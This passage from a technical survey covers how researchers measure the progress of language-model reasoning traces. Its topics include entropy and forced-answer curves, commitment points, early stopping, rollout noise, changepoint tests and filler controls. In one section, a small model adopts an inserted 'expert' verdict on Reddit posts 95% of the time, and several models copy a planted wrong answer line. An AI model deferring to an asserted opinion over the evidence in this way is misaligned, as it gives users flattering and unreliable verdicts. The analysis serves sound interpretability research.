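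In Guo's study of competition mathematics, entropy fell over correct solutions, but its pattern in incorrect solutions varied by subject. Qwen2.5-32B, which wrote one of the sets of solutions, was between 63% and 95% accurate, depending on the subject. Entropy in its incorrect solutions typically stayed flat or rose in subjects where it was less accurate. In subjects where it was more accurate, entropy sometimes fell in incorrect solutions too, but stayed higher than in correct ones. A flat curve is therefore stronger evidence that a solution is wrong than a falling curve is that it is right.

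Guo also measured the human-written solutions that come with the problems. Their entropy dropped sharply in the first few steps and then levelled off, while the entropy of Qwen2.5-32B's correct solutions declined more gradually. Guo concludes that people narrow down the possible answers early and models work toward them step by step. But the human solutions were also much more compressed, averaging 5 steps in number theory compared with the model's 10, so each human step may have covered more of the reasoning. The entropy was also measured with a separate model, Qwen3-8B, so it shows how the text affected that model's predictions rather than how the writer arrived at the answer.

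A steady fall in entropy may matter more than a large one. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that the useful signal is whether entropy falls consistently from step to step, not how much it falls overall. However, the study estimated entropy from only five sampled answers per step. With two competing answers, five samples allow only three entropy values (0, 0.50 and 0.67), so a single unusual sample can interrupt an otherwise steady fall.

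## Finding when the model settles on its own answer

A researcher can also track the probability of the model's own final answer, whether right or wrong. The procedure is the same, except that the answer scored after each cut is the one the model gave at the end of its complete trace. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which presents a method for stopping reasoning early, notes that this requires no answer key, so it works for questions with no known answer. Tracking the model's own answer is also better for explaining a wrong trace, because the reference answer's curve can show that the correct answer became less probable, but not which answer replaced it.

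An own-answer curve should always end high, because the model is about to give that answer. A rise is therefore not evidence of good reasoning, but its timing is useful. Plotting this curve with the correct-answer curve shows when the model settled on its answer and when, if ever, the correct answer became likely. The table compares the two curves for the version of the Huhulian solution with a planted mistake, again using invented probabilities.

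| Text the model has so far | Own final answer, (C) | Correct answer, (D) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| + 30% own at least one television | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| + 20% of that 30% own at least four | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| + 6% is not an option, so the answer is (C) | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The mistake is in the second sentence, but neither curve moves much there. The calculation raises both curves because a result of 6% makes the more distant options less plausible. Only in the last sentence does the probability of the model's own answer become high, and the probability of the correct answer collapses there too. The own-answer curve alone would look like that of a successful trace. If the model had found the correct answer and later abandoned it, the reference curve would have risen and fallen before the final rise in the own-answer curve.

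### The largest jump

Scalena and colleagues used own-answer curves to find where three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4) settle on an answer. They measured the probability of the model's own answer after every sentence of its reasoning, on questions from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They call the sentence with the largest rise in probability the *commitment boundary* and treat it as the point where the model settles.

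In gpt-oss-20b, that rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest in the same trace (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9, over 3,119 traces). When the researchers rescaled each trace so that 0 was the reading without reasoning and 1 was the reading after the full trace, most readings on MATH-500 were close to 0 or 1.

This is good evidence that the forced answer changes abruptly, but weaker evidence that the reasoning does. The researchers measured rises in plain probability, which makes progress at low values hard to see, so a trace could build toward its answer over many sentences and still seem to settle on it in one.

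The paper also defines the plotted value inconsistently. The main text defines it as the probability of whichever answer is leading, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the first definition, the largest rise could be for a wrong answer that the model later drops.

Depending on the question set, Gemma 4 settled after 13–23% of the trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before settling, the models often favored other answers. Scalena and colleagues call an answer a *mid-guess* if it differs from the final answer and the model's confidence is more than halfway from its starting level to its final level. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b gave its mid-guesses an average probability of 0.69, and traces with at least one mid-guess were more than twice as long as traces with none (688 tokens vs. 306).

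Separate traces of the same problem often shared intermediate guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. The guesses therefore aren't just random errors, although the model could also be giving the same placeholder each time a prompt forces it to answer.

The wording of a trace is a poor guide to whether the model has settled on an answer. Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the settling point as before it. In Qwen3-14B, roughly 12% of sentences began with "but" both before and after that point.

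### Do the later steps do nothing?

Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the settling point *epiphenomenal* and conclude that these steps have little to no influence on the final answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by 1 to 5 and forced the model to answer again. The table shows how often it still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the settling point | Changes after it |
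|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because the two conditions kept different amounts of text. When the researchers changed numbers before the settling point, they also removed everything after it. When they changed later numbers, they kept the whole trace, including an unchanged first part that was already enough to produce the answer. A fairer test would change numbers in the first part and keep the rest. If the later steps repeat the calculation or restate the answer, they might partly offset these changes.

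The model also uses the later text, since changing half of the numbers in it changed 28% of the answers. But a false number can change the model's answer even when the true number would only have confirmed it, so the original later steps may still have been redundant in these traces.

The choice of traces also limits the conclusion. The researchers kept only traces that raised the correct answer's probability by at least 0.5. This must have removed nearly all traces that ended in a wrong answer, because the correct answer's probability is low at the end of those traces. The results therefore describe successful traces in which reasoning made a large difference, and they can't show how models settle on wrong answers. Requiring a large total rise also makes a large single jump more likely.

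This method also classifies checks in hindsight. If a late check overturns the model's answer, the largest rise in probability will probably come at or after that check, so the check counts as meaningful reasoning. A check that confirms the answer comes after the settling point and counts as epiphenomenal. The same habit of checking can lead to either result, and which one isn't known until the check is done. Finding out whether checking is worthwhile would require taking every trace that looks settled at some moment and counting how many change later. Whether the redundant steps are unfaithful is a separate question, which *Reasoning Theater* examines for similar steps.

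### How often the answer changes

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* defines the settling point differently, as the last time the leading forced answer changes. Suppose the final answer takes the lead at sentence 5 with a probability of 0.30, keeps it, and jumps to 0.95 at sentence 12. Under this definition the model settles at sentence 5, while Scalena and colleagues would place the settling point at sentence 12.

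The study reports that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages combine very different tasks. The table gives the results before and after smoothing, which ignores a new answer until it has ranked first for several sentences in a row.

| Task | Answer changed at least once | Same, smoothed | Tokens after the last change | Same, smoothed |
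|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41% | 33% | 555 | 867 |
| Numerical answer | 81% | 77% | 847 | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 47% | 37% | 148 | 107 |
| Choosing a software tool | 2% | 1% | 647 | 856 |

On numerical questions, the answer usually did change. The overall rate is low largely because the model almost never changed its choice of tool. The 760-token figure is close to the mean of the four smoothed figures, while the unsmoothed figures average about 550. The tool figure must come only from traces in which the choice changed, since the others have no last change. In the smoothed data, only about a dozen of 1,000 traces meet that condition, yet they determine one of the four figures in the mean.

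An unchanged answer doesn't always mean that the model had already settled on it. A letter can stay in the lead while its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.99, and in that case the reasoning may have had a large effect. Stopping the model before it did any reasoning also lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on numerical questions.

The study repeated the measurement on harder questions. On AIME 2026, only 16% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change, or 33% with smoothing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, half of the tokens came after the last change but only 5.2% of the answers were correct, so a model can evidently settle on a wrong answer long before its reasoning ends.

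### Does becoming sure predict being right?

For Qwen3-VL-8B on the visual mathematics problems of MathVista, *The Cost of Reasoning* plots how far the final answer's probability has moved from its value without reasoning. This confidence rises similarly for right and wrong answers, which suggests that a rise doesn't indicate that the answer is correct.

According to the paper, this happens because a trace makes its own conclusion easy to predict. Once the text points clearly to "3 inches", the model gives that answer a high probability, whatever the picture shows. To test this, the researchers masked every mention of the final answer in the traces and scored the same answer again. They measured how well the probabilities ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random.

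| Text before the answer | OK-VQA (general knowledge about images) | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Full trace | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.21 | −0.03 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality, which strongly supports the explanation. On MathVista, it restored much less. The text can imply an answer without stating it, and the researchers suggest that masking may also remove numbers needed for the calculation.

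By contrast, Yu and colleagues predicted correctness fairly well by averaging the probability of the model's own answer across lines, with more weight on later ones. Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, this average ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 76–84% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 82–92% for Llama-3-8B. Counting the lines at which the final answer was the most probable did worse, at 65–79% for Qwen and 77–87% for Llama.

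The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one measures the change in probability and the other its level. Suppose the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.95 in correct traces and from 0.40 to 0.75 in incorrect ones. Both rise by 0.35, but the average level is still higher in the correct traces. The studies also agree about the end of the trace. Yu and colleagues found that adding more weight to the last lines eventually stopped helping, which they attribute to the model becoming nearly certain of its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

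The results still disagree on whether the probability rises more in correct traces than in incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues' results imply that it does, because the gap between the two widened during the reasoning. The vision-language curves show no such difference, but they come from one model and one dataset. Yu and colleagues used short traces from two small models that aren't reasoning models, and only one trace per question. Part of their result may reflect easy questions, where a model starts out both confident and correct. Comparing correct and incorrect traces for the same question would remove that explanation.

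Agreement between separately sampled traces is a more reliable sign of correctness. On MathVista, reasoning lowered the ranking score of Qwen3-VL-8B's answer probability from 0.43 to 0.22, but raised the ranking score of agreement among ten samples from 0.35 to 0.68. The drawback is the extra compute needed to generate ten traces.

### Stopping early

If a model settles on an answer well before the end of its trace, stopping it there would save time and money. But its final answer isn't available until it finishes, so the software has to use other signs to estimate whether the answer has settled.

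A forced answer that has stopped changing is an obvious but unreliable sign that the model has settled. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) forced an answer every 64 tokens in 1,500 traces from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Stopping once three answers in a row agreed, with no hedging word such as "wait", gave 50.5% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the full traces. In one trace the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it reached the correct one, 46.

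In 736 of the 1,500 traces, the forced answers agreed at some point on an answer that the model later abandoned, and 84% of those traces ended with the correct answer. Much of the reasoning after an apparent settling point was therefore useful.

Mo and colleagues argue that an early forced answer is often a placeholder, given only because the prompt requires one. A model that had settled, even on a wrong answer, should usually give the same answer to two differently worded prompts. They tested this by cutting the trace at the same points for both prompts, using both models from their main experiments. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third.

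Requiring more matching answers before stopping helped, but saved fewer tokens. A rule that required 12 matching answers still saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of its stops (216) gave an answer that the model would have abandoned if it had continued. Of these, 155 prevented the model from correcting a mistake, 16 kept a correct answer that it would have lost, and 45 gave a wrong answer that it would have replaced with another wrong one.

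The researchers tested 3,520 versions of the rule, and none met any of the three targets they had set in advance. The strictest target allowed accuracy to drop by up to 1 percentage point for a saving of at least 10%, and the loosest allowed a drop of up to 3.5 points for a saving of at least 30%.

DEER, an existing confidence-based method, met all three. At natural breaks in the reasoning, it has the model write a trial answer and stops if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. The threshold has to be chosen carefully because models differ in how confident they are. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. The original DEER therefore also checks whether the model would end its reasoning after the trial answer. On MATH-500, a version without that check had the lowest accuracy of the three the paper compared.

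Another approach, used by Scalena and colleagues and in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, is to train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its current answer will be its final one. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead looks for steps that only repeat earlier conclusions, then checks that stopping is safe. It reports an average saving of 26% across five models while preserving accuracy.

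The table compares some of the results. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Signal for stopping | Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Mo and colleagues) | Two models, competition mathematics | 28% | 6.0 |
| Confidence, using DEER (Mo and colleagues) | Same | 28% | 0.5 |
| Probe (Scalena and colleagues) | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 26% | About 2 |
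| Same | Same | 39% | About 9 |
| Same | gpt-oss-20b, ZebraLogic | 6% | 11 |
| Probe (*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*) | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 42% | 2.0 |
| Same | Qwen3-4B, numerical | 25% | 1.3 |
| Same | Same | 52% | 19.2 |

Savings of about a quarter seem possible with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy can drop quickly with larger savings. The result was particularly poor on ZebraLogic puzzles, where the probe, trained only on MATH-500, lost 11 points of accuracy and saved almost nothing. The researchers give the maximum saving as 55% in their abstract and 35% in their conclusion, and the losses in the table fit the lower figure better.

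The Qwen3-4B results on numerical questions also need caution. The loss of 1.3 points appears to come from a single question out of 78. According to the paper's text, saving 1,000 tokens on numerical questions with this probe loses about 4 points, but the detailed results show a loss of 19.2 points for 1,048 tokens.

Savings can also be smaller than they look, because a model may keep reasoning after the software signals it to stop. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the end-of-reasoning marker at the points DEER chose and let the models write their answers. In an average of 34% of responses from QwQ-32B, 16% from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and only 1% from Qwen3-14B, the model continued to reason in the answer section and later wrote a second marker. When this happened on AIME problems, the DeepSeek model wrote a median of 4,674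 tokens before the second marker.

An accurate estimate of the saving therefore has to count everything the model writes until its answer is complete. The version of DEER that Mo and colleagues tested avoids this problem by submitting the trial answer directly. Reading only one token after the answer prompt also prevents extra reasoning. But if the forced answer is a whole program or search query, the model may keep working on the problem while it writes, and the measurement may then overstate how much it had worked out before its reasoning was cut off.

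## Separating a step's effect from noise

A curve can move at a step that had no effect. The estimate of the continuation value, V, varies because it comes from a limited number of rollouts. The forced-answer probability, F, has no sampling error when researchers read it directly from the model's output probabilities, but it can shift with the wording of the answer prompt or the point where the reasoning is cut off.

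### Sampling error in rollouts

Suppose V is 0.5 both before and after a step, and each estimate comes from 50 rollouts. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.07, so their difference has a standard error of √(0.07² + 0.07²), or 0.10. Noise alone will therefore often produce an apparent change of 0.1, and it will produce a change of 0.2 or more for about one in twenty steps that have no effect.

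The last column of the table gives the true change that a standard test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Rollouts per reading | Standard error of a change, near V = 0.5 | Change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 128 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 392 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The measured effects of two consecutive steps both depend on the estimate made between them. If the estimate after step 12 is too high by chance, step 12 will seem to help and step 13 will seem to hurt. A rise followed immediately by an equal fall is therefore a common sign of noise, and the simplest check is to run new rollouts from the point between the two steps.

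New rollouts also correct for selection. If a step is singled out because its change was large, some of that change is probably due to chance, so the original estimate tends to be too big. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Cliff Tokens*, where they looked for single tokens at which V collapses. They ran 64 rollouts per token and counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, which is between 0.18 and 0.24 depending on V. They then sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first such token in each incorrect trace. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the new continuations from before the token were correct, compared with 23% of those from after it.

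The second stage matters because the threshold doesn't remove every false alarm. If V stayed at 0.5 for 1,000 tokens, about three would pass the threshold by chance. The method also takes a lot of compute. The token-by-token rollouts for 1,610 traces took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors.

### Rollouts that run out of tokens

A rollout that reaches the token limit before it gives an answer usually counts as a failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, warns that the resulting score partly measures the limit, and advises checking how often the model reaches it. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the limit of 8,192 tokens in 17.7% of its attempts on competition problems.

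The limit can create a false drop if a step starts a longer but better method, as in these invented results from 50 rollouts:

| | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | V, counting cut-offs as failures | Share correct among finished rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| After the step | 25 | 5 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

When unfinished rollouts count as wrong, V seems to fall from 0.70 to 0.60. But if they would all have ended correctly, V rose to 0.90. Leaving them out doesn't settle the question, because long attempts may be wrong more often than short ones. The researcher has to raise the length limit and run the unfinished rollouts again.

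Truncation can also hide wrong answers. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away to wash a car. Without thinking, the model wrongly recommended walking in 85–100% of its attempts. With thinking, the rate was also 85–100% when the limit was 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it was 45–95%, depending on the system prompt, which made thinking appear to help. But 35 of the attempts with thinking at that lower limit contained no recommendation, and 31 of those had been cut off mid-thought.

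### Testing hundreds of steps

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags one useless step in twenty, or about ten in a trace of 200 useless steps. Picking only the largest change has the same problem. With 50 rollouts per reading and a true V of 0.5 throughout, the largest of 200 changes will typically be about 0.27, which looks like a turning point.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among 200 tests, so a change near V = 0.5 must reach about 0.37 to count as significant. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but also most of the real changes.

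Du, Hoyle and colleagues, in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid some of this loss by using the readings on both sides of a step instead of only the two nearest ones. They assume that V stays level for a while, jumps, and then stays level again. The places where it jumps are called *changepoints*, and the researchers find them as follows:

1. An algorithm divides the trace into level stretches that fit the readings as closely as possible, with a penalty for each extra division. The researchers set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated flat traces were divided at all.
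2. They pool the rollouts in the stretch before each jump and in the stretch after it. They keep the jump only if there is at least a 95% probability that it is larger than 0.1.
3. They discard the jump if the readings can't tie it to a single step.

A step that passes all three stages is *consequential*. Pooling the readings on each side of a step makes small jumps in probability detectable. With 25 readings per side, the comparison uses 1,250 rollouts per side, and the standard error of the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.02 when the probability is near 0.5.

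Du and colleagues used simulated traces, in which they knew where V changed, to compare this method with separate tests of each step. The separate tests also checked whether the change was larger than 0.1.

| Method | Finds a jump of 0.15 | Finds a jump of 0.2 | Finds a jump of 0.3 | Flat traces with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoints | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | 0.01–0.04% |
| Separate tests | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
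| Separate tests, corrected for their number | At most 1.3% | At most 4.8% | At most 33% | At most 0.2% |

They also split the 50 real rollouts at each reading into two halves, selected steps with one half and checked them with the other. Between 97% and 99% of the changepoint selections passed this check, compared with 10–36% of the steps flagged by ordinary separate tests. Each method was judged by its own criterion, but the gap is large enough to show that many of the steps flagged by separate tests were noise.

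The method's main weakness is that it handles gradual changes poorly. When the researchers simulated a steady rise spread over ten steps, the method attributed the whole rise to one step 67% of the time. They estimate that between 2% and 13% of real traces contain such a rise, with the highest rate in long reasoning traces. The method also misses a jump that reverses after one reading, because each level stretch must contain at least two readings.

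### The answer prompt and the cut

Forced answers avoid sampling error only if the researcher scores them from the model's probabilities. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) instead samples five answers at each cut and records the fraction that match the model's final answer. This fraction can only be a multiple of 0.2, and the difference between two such fractions has a standard error of 0.32 when the true fractions are near 0.5.

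Even an exact reading can depend on the wording of the answer prompt. Mo and colleagues compared two answer prompts and found that they often drew out different answers early in a trace, but that their accuracy differed by only 0.9 percentage points over all 46,360 pairs of readings. An average over many traces may therefore look the same with either prompt even when individual curves differ. Two annotators also examined 134 cases in which repeated forced answers agreed on a wrong answer. They attributed 19% to the format of the prompt and judged that the model had truly settled on the wrong answer in only 25%.

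If a jump in the probability of the correct answer appears with only one of several differently worded prompts, that prompt probably caused it. Moving the cut one sentence earlier or later similarly tests the cut point. If a dip disappears when the cut moves, the original cut may have interrupted a calculation.

Some models also resume reasoning instead of answering when prompted. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* excludes those responses, because an answer reached after more reasoning doesn't show what the model could answer when its reasoning was cut off. But a model may be most likely to resume when it hasn't finished working out the answer. The excluded responses should therefore be counted at each cutoff position, because the remaining ones could make the answer seem available earlier than it is.

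### Controls for a single step

Once a jump passes these checks, the researcher can test what about the step caused it by replacing the step with other text and scoring both the correct answer, (D), and a plausible wrong one, (C). The table illustrates this with invented readings for the multiplication in the Huhulian solution.

| Text in place of the step | F for (D) | F for (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.22 |
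| Filler of the same length | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| The original calculation, giving 7.2% | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| A false calculation, giving 4.67% | 0.04 | 0.93 |

The filler raises the probability of both answers by about the same proportion, which suggests that the model has become more likely to give a letter but no better at choosing one. Scoring (D) alone would have made the filler look mildly helpful. The original calculation step has a gain of 1.08, and filler of the same length reproduces 0.14 of that. The wrong answer should be one the model might give, such as the most common wrong answer in its rollouts.

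Filler needs this kind of comparison because it can improve a model's answers. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), placing 50 counting tokens between the question and the answer raised Kimi's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task that required recalling two facts and adding them. With 50 dots, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 24.1%. The same kind of filler did not help when placed before the question, so the model apparently uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read.

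Comparing a step with only one filler is not enough. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B and found that the benefit depended on the filler, the prompt and the task. Some fillers lowered accuracy because the model wrote a long response instead of using its short answer format. Outperforming only a filler like that doesn't show that a step is useful.

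The false calculation in the last row tests whether the model copies an answer from the text without checking it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, ran a similar test using solutions to grade-school problems, each ending with a line that states the answer. When the reasoning was correct but the final line was wrong, the accuracy of several models with about 7 billion parameters fell to zero or nearly zero. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so about 1% of the time.

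The answer line also distorted the apparent importance of the other steps. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solutions included the line, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed it first. A researcher who ran only the first version would have concluded that the last third contained the essential reasoning.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found much less copying. When the researchers swapped a wrong answer into the reasoning, models followed it only about 6–8% of the time. Removing statements of the answer made little or no difference, which fits Garcia's finding that Qwen2.5-3B still solved 96% of the problems without the answer line. The findings differ on what a model does when the reasoning and the stated answer conflict. That seems to vary with the model and the format, so the control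 has to be repeated for each new set-up.

### Comparing traces of different lengths

Researchers often average curves by relative position, so that every trace runs from 0% to 100%. Suppose a 10-step trace and a 200-step trace both reach the answer at the eighth step, which is 80% of the way through the first trace and 4% of the way through the second. At the 50% mark, the average combines a trace that hasn't yet reached the answer with one that reached it long before. If short traces come mainly from easy questions, the average also mixes differences in difficulty with differences in progress.

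*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead lines traces up from the end. It keeps a fixed number of readings before the end of each trace and marks the missing ones in shorter traces so that they don't affect the result. Lining traces up this way is better for studying how a model settles on an answer. But only long traces have readings far from the end, so the left side of the curve describes a different group of traces from the right side. Plotting the number of traces at each position shows this change, and comparing traces of the same question removes much of the difference in difficulty.

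Length also affects scores that pick out an extreme value, such as the deepest dip or the largest jump, because a longer trace has more chances to produce one. Mallappa found this in a popular method that scores a trace by its lowest average token confidence over any 2,048-token window. On competition problems, this score ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one for the same problem 58.5% of the time, while preferring the shorter trace picked the correct one 71.5% of the time. After Mallappa removed the part of the confidence score that length could explain, its accuracy fell to 48.6%, no better than chance. The study covers one small model and measures confidence in the reasoning's own tokens instead of an answer, but any claim about the largest jump in an answer curve should include the same comparison with length.

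### Repeating the measurement on another trace

New rollouts can confirm that a step changed V in one trace, but testing whether the same kind of step would matter in another trace requires sampling more traces for the same question.

Scalena and colleagues examined the intermediate answers that gpt-oss-20b favored before its final one, checking whether the same intermediate answer appeared at a similar relative position in different traces. The median standard deviation of its position was 0.005, compared with 0.011 when they shuffled the positions among problems. The comparison is essential because even unrelated positions had a small spread, only about twice as large as the one they measured.

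### Few steps pass the test

Du and colleagues applied their changepoint method to solutions from three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They took 30 problems from each of six sets, ranging from grade-school word problems to AIME, and generated ten solutions per problem with the models' thinking mode off. They also ran the smallest model with thinking on for three of the sets. They treated each paragraph as a step and ran 50 rollouts after each one. They measured a step's importance by its *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning for the change in V that the step causes. They usually calculated V for the model's own final answer.

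Only about 2% of steps were consequential in the smallest model's solutions without thinking, and about 0.5% were with thinking on. Nearly every solution to the hardest problems had at least one consequential step, while many solutions to easy problems had none.

The percentages are low partly because the sum of squared changes in V for the correct answer can't average more than 0.25. That allows at most 25 changes of 0.1 on average, or 5% of the steps in a 500-step trace. The limit is looser for the model's own answer, but it still doesn't grow with the length of the trace. The test also misses about half of all jumps of 0.15 and discards jumps it can't attribute to one step. The 2% therefore counts only clearly established jumps, and the true share of steps that change V by more than 0.1 is probably higher.

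A necessary step can have a low advantage, because V barely changes over work the model does reliably. Du and colleagues considered measuring necessity as the difference between V after the step and V after whatever the model would have written instead. They prove that this difference equals the advantage divided by the probability of writing a different step. For a step that the model writes 90% of the time, dividing by 0.1 multiplies the sampling error by ten. With 50 rollouts, the error would grow from 0.10 to 1.0, making the result useless without far more data.

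In correct solutions written without thinking, the steps most often found to be consequential expressed doubt or checked earlier work. But such steps can look alike and have very different effects. In one geometry problem, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and V didn't change. Later it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." This check uncovered a wrong sign, and V rose from about 52% to 94%. That rise is more than five standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it even in a trace of several hundred steps. The second sentence names a specific possible error, but a reader would have to redo the geometry to know that the suspicion was right.

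### Six patterns

Du and colleagues also sorted whole traces by the shape of their V curves. They call an estimate of V high if it is at least 0.64, which is enough to be confident that V itself is above 0.5.

| Pattern | Definition |
|---|---|
| High throughout | Every reading is high |
| Gradual climb | Starts below high and ends high, with no single step making up half of the climb |
| Sudden climb | Starts below high and ends high, with one step making up at least half of the climb |
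| Dip and recover | Starts and ends high, but isn't high at some point in between |
| Reached high but ends low | Is high at some point but not at the end |
| Never high | No reading is high |

The share of traces in which the probability of the correct answer was high throughout rose from 24% to 61% when the smallest model used thinking. Without thinking, the share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. Nearly all of the increase came from traces in which the probability would otherwise never have been high. The researchers conclude that thinking and scale help mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts writing, and much less because it recovers partway through.

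The figures are probably sound. The researchers excluded the 19% of thinking traces that had more than 600 steps, most likely on hard problems, but even if none of those had been high throughout, the share would still have been 49%. Sampling error also biases the comparison against the finding, because each extra reading gives a trace another chance to fail. If the true V were 0.75 for 100 readings, there would be a 95% chance that at least one estimate fell below 0.64 and the trace was classed as "dip and recover". Thinking traces have more readings, yet more of them were classed as high throughout.

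However, the figures don't fully support the conclusion. V at the start is the model's accuracy after it has reasoned, so anything that makes the model more accurate must raise the average starting V. A high V at the first step shows that the model will probably solve the problem, perhaps through hundreds of necessary steps. Showing that it had already solved the problem would have required a high F.

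Only 1–3% of incorrect traces from the models without thinking favored their wrong answer from start to finish, compared with 12% from the thinking model. The thinking model reached its wrong answers gradually more often than suddenly (59% vs. 24%), while the models without thinking were somewhat more likely to reach them suddenly. Trace length may explain part of this difference, because when a trace is split into more steps, each step tends to account for less of the total rise in the wrong answer's probability.

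### A hint that settles the answer

In another experiment, Du and colleagues used 100 Reddit posts in which the poster asked whether they had behaved badly and readers had clearly said yes. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, for its verdict, then asked again after adding a sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong.

At least one step was consequential in 58% of the traces without the hint, compared with 15% of those with it. The traces were of similar length (19 steps on average without the hint and 16 with it), so the difference doesn't come from having fewer steps to test. The difference also appeared in the 37 cases where the model had sided with the author even without the hint.

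The model agreed with the expert 95% of the time, so the hint must usually have brought V for that answer close to 1 before the reasoning began, leaving little room for any step to change it. The experiment used one small model, one hint and one trace per prompt, and it did not include a control sentence of similar length without an opinion.

### Judging importance from the text

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so it would help if another model could find the consequential steps by reading the trace. Du and colleagues gave four Qwen models the question, the correct answer, the full solution and one step at a time, and asked how much that step had changed the chance of reaching the final answer. They scored each model by how many of its highest-ranked steps were labeled consequential from rollouts, on a scale where random ranking gets about 0.02. The labels contain sampling error, so even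 rankings based on half of the rollouts scored only about 0.6 against labels from the other half.

The best judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 0.065. When the judges estimated V before and after the step, the difference between the two estimates did no better than chance at any model size, perhaps because it combines the errors of both.

Training the judges on measured values helped mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where they scored 0.28–0.30, compared with 0.065–0.10 on correct solutions. The researchers note that some of the success on wrong solutions may be easy to explain, because the consequential step there is often the one that states the answer.

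These results are strong evidence that small and medium-sized models can't reliably pick out important steps by reading. A stronger judge might do better. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, GPT-5.5 came close to methods based on the model's own beliefs. But whether a step changes V depends on how often this particular model would have reached the correct answer without it, and a single trace doesn't show even a strong judge what the model would have written on other attempts.

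## Using step scores to find mistakes

A drop in a step score may suggest that the model made a mistake at that step. To test this, researchers need to define a mistake without using the score. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a set of mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. It counts a step as wrong if, for example, the step contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a gap that affects the solution's validity. The task is to find the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none.

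Steps after the first mistake are harder to judge, because a step can follow logically from a false premise. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels prefixes instead of steps, and every prefix that includes the first mistake counts as wrong. In the Huhulian solution with the planted mistake, the first wrong step is the sentence that changes 24% to 20%. The next sentence multiplies correctly but carries the error forward. In the invented readings for that trace, the correct answer's probability fell sharply two steps after the mistake.

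### A correct step should add information

Ton and colleagues assume that every correctly executed step adds information about the correct answer, so a step that adds none is probably wrong. They also assume that an incorrect step produces nothing that helps predict the correct answer. From these assumptions, they prove that once a model reaches a subtask it never learned to do, neither that step nor any later one adds information.

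Their measure is

information gain at step j = average of [ln p(Y | steps 1 to j) − ln p(Y | steps 1 to j−1)]

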